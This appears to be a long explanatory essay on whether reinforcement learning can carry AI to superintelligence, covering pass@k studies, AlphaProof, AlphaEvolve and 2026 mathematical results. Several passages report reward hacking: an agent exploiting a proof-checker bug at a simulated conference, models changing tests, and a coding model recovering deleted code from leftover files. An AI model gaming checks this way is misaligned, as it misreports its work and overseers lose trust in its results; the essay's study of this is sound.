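Genewein and colleagues ask what could turn AGI into superintelligence. RL is not one of the four routes they list, but the routes describe what would grow or change, so this omission counts against RL less than it seems to.

On the scaling route, developers keep adding computing, data and larger models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together increase effective computing about tenfold. The supply of good text grows much more slowly and may run out later this decade. RL is one of the main ways around that limit, because an agent in a simulation produces more data when it gets more computing. RL is also a growing share of what companies are scaling. Over the past year, post-training, much of it RL on artificial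 tasks, has begun to overtake pretraining as the largest user of computing.

A new paradigm is harder to assess because nobody knows what it would be. Genewein and colleagues mention explicit world models, chips that work more like neurons, and pretraining based on RL, so the category includes both LeCun's bet and Silver's. RL is the new paradigm if Silver is right, but it may have little to do with the breakthrough if that turns out to be a more efficient chip.

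Superintelligence could also come from a large group of agents, none of them much more capable than a person. They might form an automated corporation, in which a chief executive could talk to every employee at once and would need few middle managers. Human organisations benefit from working in parallel and from having different specialists, but it is unclear whether a million copies of one model would have the benefit of different specialists. RL might train the individual agents, but much of the group's further capability could come from markets and the division of labour, so this route depends on RL the least.

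Such a group would still need a reliable way to tell good work from bad. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and this form of reward hacking spread quickly through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

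The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. It can do this by improving the code and chips, by producing better training data, or by specialising and putting the resources this saves into further specialisation. AlphaZero improved through data, growing stronger by training on its own games while its network design stayed the same. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches through programs written by a language model, has found better algorithms and chip circuits without that kind of training loop.

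Both kinds of improvement need a score, though. Genewein and colleagues warn that recursive improvement may stall or go wrong if nobody can evaluate the results quickly and accurately enough. So good rewards would still be difficult to find even if another method replaced RL.

### Capability and its effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think that people and organisations, more than the abilities of AI, will determine how fast society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which all three published in 2026, describes AI as transformative and predicts that it will keep improving quickly. But even if AI designs new drugs in days, the drugs still have to go through clinical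 trials that take years. The three researchers want to find out which parts of the process could safely go faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that there is a "growing chasm" in capability between tasks with answers that are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents had written. Yet Genewein and colleagues report that AI produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch in 2026, many with proofs that a computer could check. We would expect this pattern if much recent progress comes from RL with verifiable rewards. It supports both the view that RL is powerful and the view that its reach has been limited. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, which will show whether the gap is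 closing.

Silver and Sutton would answer that agents can learn from the consequences of open-ended work. When other scientists build on a paper, that is a kind of reward, although it may take years to arrive. Falling costs are another reason to expect pressure on institutions. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. Companies and countries that adopted AI early would gain an advantage, and others would have to follow.

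However, cheap computing does not shorten clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues' argument also does not depend on RL failing, because a laboratory could have a superintelligent system while hospitals were still deciding whether to use the previous one.

### What each position predicts

Some of these positions are compatible, but each leads to an expectation that the others do not share or do not need.

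| Position | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Silver | An agent with no human data will rediscover language and mathematics in simulation, then go beyond them. |
| Sutton | Agents that never stop learning from real experience will overtake models whose weights stay fixed after training. |
| Hassabis and Antonoglou | The first AGI will have a foundation model at its core, with RL and search added. |
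| LeCun | Models that learn to predict the physical world will succeed where language models fail, with little or no use of rewards. |
| Karpathy | More RL of the current kind will not produce a dependable AI employee without several new training methods. |
| Sutskever | A new principle of learning will let AI master a job with about as little practice as a person needs. |
| Genewein and colleagues, on collectives | Superintelligence could emerge from a large group even if individual models stop improving at about human level. |
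| Kapoor and colleagues | Even very rapid gains in capability will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. |

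## Does reinforcement learning give a language model new abilities?

In Go, reinforcement learning (RL) found moves that nobody had taught the program. It is less clear whether RL also finds new methods for language models, which start with a huge number of methods learned from human writing. When R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose sharply during training, the model may have learned to solve problems that it couldn't solve before. But it may also have been able to solve most of them already, perhaps once in 50 attempts, and only become more consistent. In that case, pretraining would limit what RL can achieve.

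### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by giving the base model many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. For $n$ problems, therefore,

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

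Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.05 per attempt. After RL, it solves seven of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other three.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model does much better than the base model. But the base model overtakes it at 24 attempts, and with 100 it solves nearly all the problems, including the three that the trained model can no longer solve. In this example, RL made seven existing solutions common, eliminated three others and added none.

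### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025) that real models behave much like this. They compared models trained with RL on mathematics with the base models they started from, which were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. They ran similar comparisons for programming and for questions about images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts on the hardest tests. The RL-trained models led at one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

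The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. For two problems, Yue and colleagues also calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that they were among its most likely kinds of answer. Longer training did not raise pass@256, which fell from 67.2% to 64.3% over 450 steps, even as accuracy on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%.

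Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. A Qwen model trained on R1's solutions solved clearly more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts both were given. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation gives a model new ways of reasoning and that current RL does not.

They attribute the contrast with Go to the number of possible actions, which is vastly larger for text. RL on text therefore depends on pretraining to supply plausible attempts, but this also confines the search to those attempts. An attempt that strays far from what the base model would normally write is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so RL mostly strengthens solutions the model already produces.

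Their evidence that RL adds little is stronger than their evidence that it removes much. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six different RL algorithms, pass@256 on new olympiad-level problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, a set of easier competition problems, all six trained versions scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts.

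### Is one success in a thousand an ability?

Lucky guesses can raise pass@k scores, but they do not explain the main result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME questions that the model could guess without reasoning, and read the successful solutions to the hardest of those that remained. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six. Programming problems provide stronger evidence, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests, and the base models caught up there too.

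Lucky guessing does spoil some comparisons. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,024 attempts at each question in GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question. The base model of Qwen3-14B answered 100% of the questions correctly at least once, and its RL-trained version 97.5%. Random guessing would reach 99% after 16 attempts, so these scores are almost useless for comparing the models' reasoning.

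A deeper problem is that, as $k$ grows, pass@k depends less on how reliably a model solves problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that the measure ends up counting every problem the model has any chance of solving. Language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts any of them could solve every problem. AlphaGo Zero likewise began by playing Go at random and could in principle have produced a brilliant game, but that doesn't mean training taught it nothing. Yue and colleagues accept that testing with an astronomical number of attempts would be meaningless, but they consider 128 or 1,024 realistic.

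Other papers use different cutoffs. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, arguing that allowing more rewards flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes counting the problems that a model solves with at least a chosen probability. In the example with ten problems, the base model gets credit for all ten at a threshold of 1% but none at 50%, while the trained model gets credit for seven at both thresholds.

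The right threshold depends on whether a person or a computer can identify the correct answer. A proof that turns up once in 1,000 attempts is valuable if a computer can check them all. But a client who can't tell which of 1,000 legal opinions is correct has no use for the one that is. When answers can't be checked like this, acquiring an ability mostly means turning a rare success into a dependable one.

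### Problems that became solvable

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that RL can create an ability by improving its parts. They invented four systems of rules so that the models could not rely on memory. One imitates a cipher machine with three letter wheels, on which combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Google's Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a base model had never solved in 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. On these newly solved chains, it succeeded about 60% of the time.

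This can happen because improvements at each step multiply, as in the earlier 20-step task. If RL raises the success rate per step from 30% to 70%, the success rate for a five-step chain rises from 0.24% to 16.8%, even though the model has never practised a chain.

Yue and colleagues could still count this as making existing answers more likely. A base model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The two groups therefore disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. Either way, the models learned to complete long problems that had never earned them a reward, though in the process the Llama and Gemma models got worse at certain single operations they had already mastered.

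Cheng and colleagues found that RL can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves. They trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics for 200 steps and gave both the trained model and its base model 1,024 attempts at each problem. In BoxNet, the model plans how to move boxes to their targets.

| Test | Base, 1 attempt | After RL, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | After RL, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
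| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The opposite results on the two AIME contests mean little, because each contest has only 30 problems and each shift comes from two of them. For three of those four problems, the change depends on one to three correct answers out of 1,024.

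BoxNet is stronger evidence, because the trained model solved 17 more puzzles out of 100. A Gemma model went from solving 16 to solving 30, even though its accuracy on a single attempt fell. It failed one puzzle in all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it 749 times afterwards. But RL can also make a model lose a skill. Qwen's base model solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL on mathematics and programming, every program it wrote for that problem was too slow.

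Cheng and colleagues don't think that gains like those on BoxNet require new strategies. In their theory, a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and RL changes how often it chooses each one. Pass@1,024 is most sensitive to problems that the model solves about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising a success rate from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 400 lifts the chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts from 23% to 92%, even though the model could already solve it occasionally. Cheng and colleagues also sorted the answers to 240 questions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that did not appear in the base model's answers. This is only weak evidence that RL produced new strategies, because the comparison used just 16 base model answers per question.

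### Help from a teacher, and longer training

A model learns nothing from RL on problems where its every attempt fails, so one remedy is to show it how to solve a few of them. Cai, Fang and colleagues did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). In each of three rounds, they gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the edge of its ability. They then trained it on a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near that edge, and ran ordinary RL on problems of suitable difficulty.

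RL with the teacher raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, whereas RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models had left 538 test problems unsolved, and 226 of these became solvable. Another 38 problems that the base models had solved were no longer solved. The result does not show that RL alone can make new problems solvable, because the teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation. Cai and colleagues compared their method with the base model and with ordinary RL, but not with a model trained only on the teacher's solutions.

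Another proposed remedy is to train for longer. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training, which they called ProRL, let models solve a wider range of problems. Cheng and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with that work, with the largest gains where the base model solved few problems.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) tested a later version, ProRL v2, along with 19 other RL-trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All started from models that already reasoned at length. Yang split each gain in accuracy into three parts: finishing an answer before the length limit, being right more often among finished answers, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight of its attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then checked 144 cases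 in which only the RL-trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only five. In most of the others, the starting model found the answer when given more attempts.

At the length limit used in training, ProRL v2's entire gain in physics came from finishing more of its answers. Yang also found three problems that ProRL v2 solved in at least half its attempts and its starting model never solved, and none where the reverse was true. Across the models, however, the number of training steps was almost unrelated to the number of such problems gained. This is modest support for prolonged training, and it comes from models that imitation had already improved.

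Answers cut off at the length limit may also have inflated the results of the curriculum study. One of its starting models, a reasoning model, solved only 15% of MATH500 on the first attempt. Yang found that at least 85% of the answers that smaller reasoning models finished on the same test were correct. Many of the larger model's answers were therefore probably cut off, and part of its later improvement may have come from learning to finish them.

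### What seems to decide the outcome

What RL adds depends most on the starting model's success rate. If the model already solves a problem now and then, RL mainly makes it more reliable. RL can add the most when the model almost always fails at the whole task but can often do the parts, as with the chains of operations. If it can't do the parts either, no attempt earns a reward, and the model needs a teacher or easier problems first.

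The choice of training problems also affects what a model can solve. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training problems, it solved 67 of the BoxNet puzzles within 1,024 attempts instead of 51. On CodeContests, the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts fell to 60.5%, slightly below the base model's, even though its accuracy on a single attempt rose.

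A third condition is how much variety survives the training. Yue and colleagues raised pass@128 by generating 32 attempts per question during training instead of 8, though the base model still scored higher. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, showed that a model can be accurate without losing so much variety. They had the base model of Qwen3-4B write answers, but replaced its next token wherever the RL-trained version preferred a different one, which happened for only about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, RL had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the mixture achieved about 90% of that gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, achieved 35% of it. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL-trained model 61.4%. The base model evidently had most of the necessary skill but went wrong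 at a small number of tokens.

The largest unknown is whether these results hold at larger scale. None of the comparisons includes a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the training runs lasted between 100 and 460 steps. R1-Zero has about 20 times that many parameters and trained for thousands of steps. The comparisons also don't include the systems that produced new mathematical proofs in 2026.

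Longer training could matter because improvements can build on one another. If a model solves a problem 0.24% of the time, about 4% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct one. If its success rate rises to 16.8%, 95% of groups will. A problem that was of little use for training has become useful, and learning to solve it may help the model solve a harder one, much as AlphaGo Zero faced a stronger opponent as it improved. Cai and colleagues' three rounds of training provide early evidence on whether such gains continue. For one Qwen model, the number of training problems it could not solve in 256 attempts fell from 113 to 41 in the first round, then rose slightly to 45. A second model also made most of its progress in the first round. For a third, the number fell in every round, from 88 to 71, then 58, then 48.

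## Can systems trained on human data go beyond human knowledge?

The comparisons of base models with RL-trained ones used problems whose answers people already knew, so they can't show whether a system that learned from people can discover something nobody knows. Silver doubts that language models can go far beyond what people know. In his WIRED interview, he imagines releasing one in a society that believes the earth is flat. Unless the model could interact with the world, he says, it would remain a flat-earther even if it kept improving its own code.

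### What the arguments for a ceiling predict

Silver and Sutton make the same argument by imagining a model from 5,000 years ago, which would have explained events by spirits. A model from 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People made that progress by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. A system that can't do this, Silver and Sutton write, will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

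Silver's argument implies that a model trained on a society's texts will repeat any error the whole society shares, even with more computing. This holds only if the texts contain nothing that could settle the question. A society can hold a false belief and still record observations that contradict it. Flat-earth texts might mention that ships disappear over the horizon hull first, or that the earth casts a round shadow on the moon. A model good at finding the best explanation for such records could work out that the earth is round.

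Genewein and colleagues discuss a different limit, the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People have already translated the world into the words and symbols that language models learn from. According to the hypothesis, a model can combine existing concepts in new ways but can't form a fundamentally new one, such as force, because only an agent that experiences physical reality can do that. The model could still be superhuman, but only through its speed and memory.

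They illustrate this with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but whose text contains only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Under the abstraction barrier, a model can therefore produce new results from existing concepts but not new basic concepts.

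The example is a poor test of the hypothesis, though, because the model would lack evidence as well as concepts. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain, which was an early sign that the theory was incomplete. The best astronomers of 1600 measured positions to within about 60 arcseconds, so a century of their records would not have revealed the difference. People also needed more than 200 years to get from Newton to general relativity. A fairer test would be to train a model on texts up to 1904 and see whether it arrives at special relativity, which Einstein published the following year. Most of the necessary measurements and mathematics were in print by 1904.

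The strong form of the ceiling argument is that a system trained on human data can't discover anything people don't already know. Silver and Sutton make a narrower claim, about systems that only imitate. Mathematics is a good place to test both claims because a program can check every step of a proof.

### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have formal proofs of this kind.

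The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* describes AlphaProof as two networks, a formalizer and a solver. Training works as follows:

1. The formalizer, a language model, translates problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of training problems at 80 million.
2. The solver also begins as a pretrained language model. It then trains on mathematics, code and Lean, including formal proofs by human mathematicians.
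3. The solver attempts the problems, using AlphaZero's method to search for a proof. It receives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise.
4. Training makes the successful steps more likely, and the improved solver tries again. This loop generated the 100 million proofs that AlphaProof added to its 100,000 or so human ones.

Proving a theorem in Lean is a little like playing a board game. The position consists of the facts established so far and the goal that remains, and the moves are proof steps called tactics. Suppose the goal is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The solver starts with $a = 2m$ and $b = 2n$, and has to find a whole number $k$ for which $a + b = 2k$. If it tries $k = m + n$, the remaining goal is $2m + 2n = 2(m + n)$, which a standard algebra tactic can prove. If it tries $k = m$, the remaining goal is $2m + 2n = 2m$, which is false unless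 $n$ is zero, so the solver has to go back and try another move.

Even when the formalizer mistranslates a problem, the solver gets a valid exercise, because Lean checks the proof against the translated statement. This lets AlphaProof practise on far more problems than people could translate by hand.

AlphaProof also trains on individual problems that are especially hard for it. For each one, it creates many variants and runs reinforcement learning on only these and the original. Even if every attempt at the original fails, the solver can earn a first reward by proving a variant, and what it learns may help with the original.

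At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest in the contest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a program for geometry, it reached the silver-medal standard. People had supplied the first proofs AlphaProof learned from, the original problems its training set was built from, and Lean, the formal language it writes proofs in. The result doesn't show that a system can go beyond human knowledge, because the people who set Olympiad problems already know the solutions.

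### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, did find something new. It searches for better computer programs. People give it a program to improve and a second program that scores the results. A language model writes many modified versions, and the computer runs and scores each one. The best versions become examples for the next round. The scores guide the search much as rewards would, but the language model's weights don't change, so the search involves no reinforcement learning.

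AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4-by-4 matrix consists of four 2-by-2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method first to the blocks and then to the numbers within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

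The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds because the method also works on blocks within blocks. For matrices with $4^{10}$ rows, or about a million, it needs $48^{10}$ multiplications instead of $49^{10}$, which is almost a fifth fewer. Hassabis calls the discovery AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment", after the AlphaGo move that experts first took for a mistake.

Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as a system that finds solutions beyond its training data. Its new algorithm is compatible with the abstraction barrier, since it arranges familiar additions and multiplications in a new way. But the discovery contradicts the strong form of the ceiling argument, because a language model trained largely on human text proposed the changes, and an automatic score was enough to guide it to an algorithm nobody had known.

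### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Language models have since learned to do advanced mathematics without a checker guiding every step. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems, writing its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The software developer Willison noted that it used no tools and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for the contest. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes the result to reinforcement learning methods meant to improve reasoning in many domains. This is unusually direct public evidence about the role of RL in such models, but it predates the discoveries of 2026.

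In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The Navier–Stokes result followed in September. OpenAI also published ten results from a version of its Astra model, in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the computing needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000 at the company's prices. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated the arguments into Lean afterwards.

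On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning.

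People chose the problems, and earlier mathematicians had developed the concepts and many of the techniques. But a single prompt leaves a person little room to steer the proof. After the release, several leading experts on formal proof wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems" (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026).

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog. The Lean code does not always cover the whole paper, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result, according to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. One paper proves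 Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and the number of problems the model attempted, but it doesn't explain how the company trained the model. RL on mathematics probably helped, given how OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning models, but the announcement doesn't give enough information to estimate how much.

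### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of their number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

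Alpöge set the direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the timeline in Alpöge's announcement. The timeline begins with a result from OpenAI's October release and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general hypothesis. The OpenAI result was related to an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers.

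Stepanov's argument counts points by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every point is a zero that repeats ten times, there can be at most 100 points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, because finding one would be something like differentiating a whole number.

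Alpöge had two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the search to a comparable situation for whole numbers. There he and Claude tried to imitate repeated zeros with theta lifts, an established technique that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed chaining about $\sqrt{X}$ of these lifts together to deal with primes up to $X$, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge, who is not an expert in some of the theory involved, wrote that near the end "Claude far outpaced me".

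Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, which ran to 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, which rules out the mismatch found in some of OpenAI's Lean code. Several independently written programs then checked the proof, including two that have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false one.

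Mathematicians know from the proof that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true, but they don't yet have a complete, readable explanation of why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a team at Anthropic, again working with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines within five days. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page explanation with the help of several AI models, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

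Alpöge's announcement describes how he and Claude found the proof but not how Anthropic trained Claude, so, like OpenAI's manuscripts, it leaves open how much RL contributed. The AI-assisted proof went beyond what people knew, but people might also have proved the hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician who worked without AI, has a draft proof of more than 900 pages, which he says is far from ready.

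### New theorems, new concepts and new physics

These results refute the strong form of the ceiling argument. Systems that learned from human text have found theorems and algorithms that no one knew before, in some cases with little human guidance.

The narrower claim, that imitation alone can't take a system beyond human knowledge, is harder to test. AlphaProof learned by RL, AlphaEvolve had a score to guide it, and neither OpenAI nor Alpöge has explained what training produced the 2026 results. If RL was essential, Silver and Sutton can reasonably count those results as evidence for learning from experience. But the results would still be evidence against the idea that a system must avoid human data to surpass human knowledge, which is one of the main reasons for Silver's new company to start from scratch.

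The flat-earth argument still holds despite the example of mathematics, because mathematics doesn't need new observations. Mathematicians have already written down the axioms, and if the Riemann hypothesis follows from them, a system could prove it by reasoning for long enough. But reasoning alone can't give a model the mass of a particle that nobody has measured.

Whether the abstraction barrier holds depends on what counts as a new concept. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas. So far, Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection, since both theta lifts and Stepanov's argument already existed. But Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that the proof is too long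 and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere.

Even if the proof only combines existing concepts, it makes the barrier less important in practice, because it settled a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years. A system limited to human concepts could therefore still be far better than people at using them.

The game-playing programs also give some reason to doubt that forming concepts requires experience of the physical world. AlphaGo Zero learned to recognise important Go patterns without any human games, and MuZero built its own internal description of Atari games from the images on the screen. Lerchner could reply that people had already designed the games and decided what counted as a move or a reward. It is also unclear whether the programs' internal patterns are concepts in his sense, which must be stable enough to use for understanding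 something else. A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts up to a certain date, such as 1800, and see whether it invents group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, which took shape in the following decades and required no laboratory.

Discovering new physics would also require experiments. A model can find promising hypotheses in existing papers. Hassabis describes an AI "co-scientist" that read decades of literature and arrived at the same explanation for a form of antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing. But the researchers had confirmed the explanation with experiments, and the co-scientist had not. Genewein and colleagues expect the need for experiments to limit the pace of discovery even for a system that can invent new concepts. Such a system might propose a thousand biological mechanisms in an afternoon, but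 testing which of them are real would still involve cells and chemical reactions that take as long as they do now.

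## Where rewards come from when there is no score

The rules of Go determine who won, and Lean checks whether a proof is correct. Nothing comparable exists for a business plan, a history essay or advice to a worried parent, so developers must construct a reward to train a system on such work by reinforcement learning. They use programs that check answers, specially built practice environments, AI judges with written checklists, simulators and real-world measurements. All of these can also reward unwanted behavior.

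### Answers that a program can check

A program that checks answers covers only what its programmers thought to check. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by changing the tests.

Even a correct answer that a model reached without cheating can come with poor reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. They then tested whether the model's written reasoning had any effect on its answer. To do this, they cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, the measure is

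$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last, the score is 0, and the reasoning made no difference. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second half, the score is about 0.27, measured in bits. A second measure shows whether another model can get the answer from the reasoning alone, without seeing the question.

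Training improved accuracy, but the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. On 18 tasks the first measure ended below 0.1, meaning the model had more or less settled on its answer before it started to reason. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. Yu and colleagues repaired much of this by adding the two measures to the reward, which improved both and left accuracy unchanged.

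These were small models, and many of the puzzles evidently didn't require written reasoning. The result doesn't cast doubt on the 2026 proofs that Lean has checked, because Lean checks the reasoning itself. It matters more in subjects such as medicine or law, where a reader might rely on the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

### Purpose-built environments

To give agents practice at longer work, the coding company Cursor builds some tasks by deleting a feature from a working program. The agent has to write the feature again, and the program's existing tests determine whether it succeeded. Almost any well-tested program can supply such tasks. Cursor generated 25 times as many artificial tasks for one model as for its predecessor, Composer 2.

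According to the website Random Chaos, the model got around some of these exercises by recovering information about the deleted code from leftover files. In one case, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program. This was impressive, but it wasn't the skill the exercise was supposed to teach.

Making the environments realistic is another difficulty. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that they have to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake.

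### Judges and rubrics

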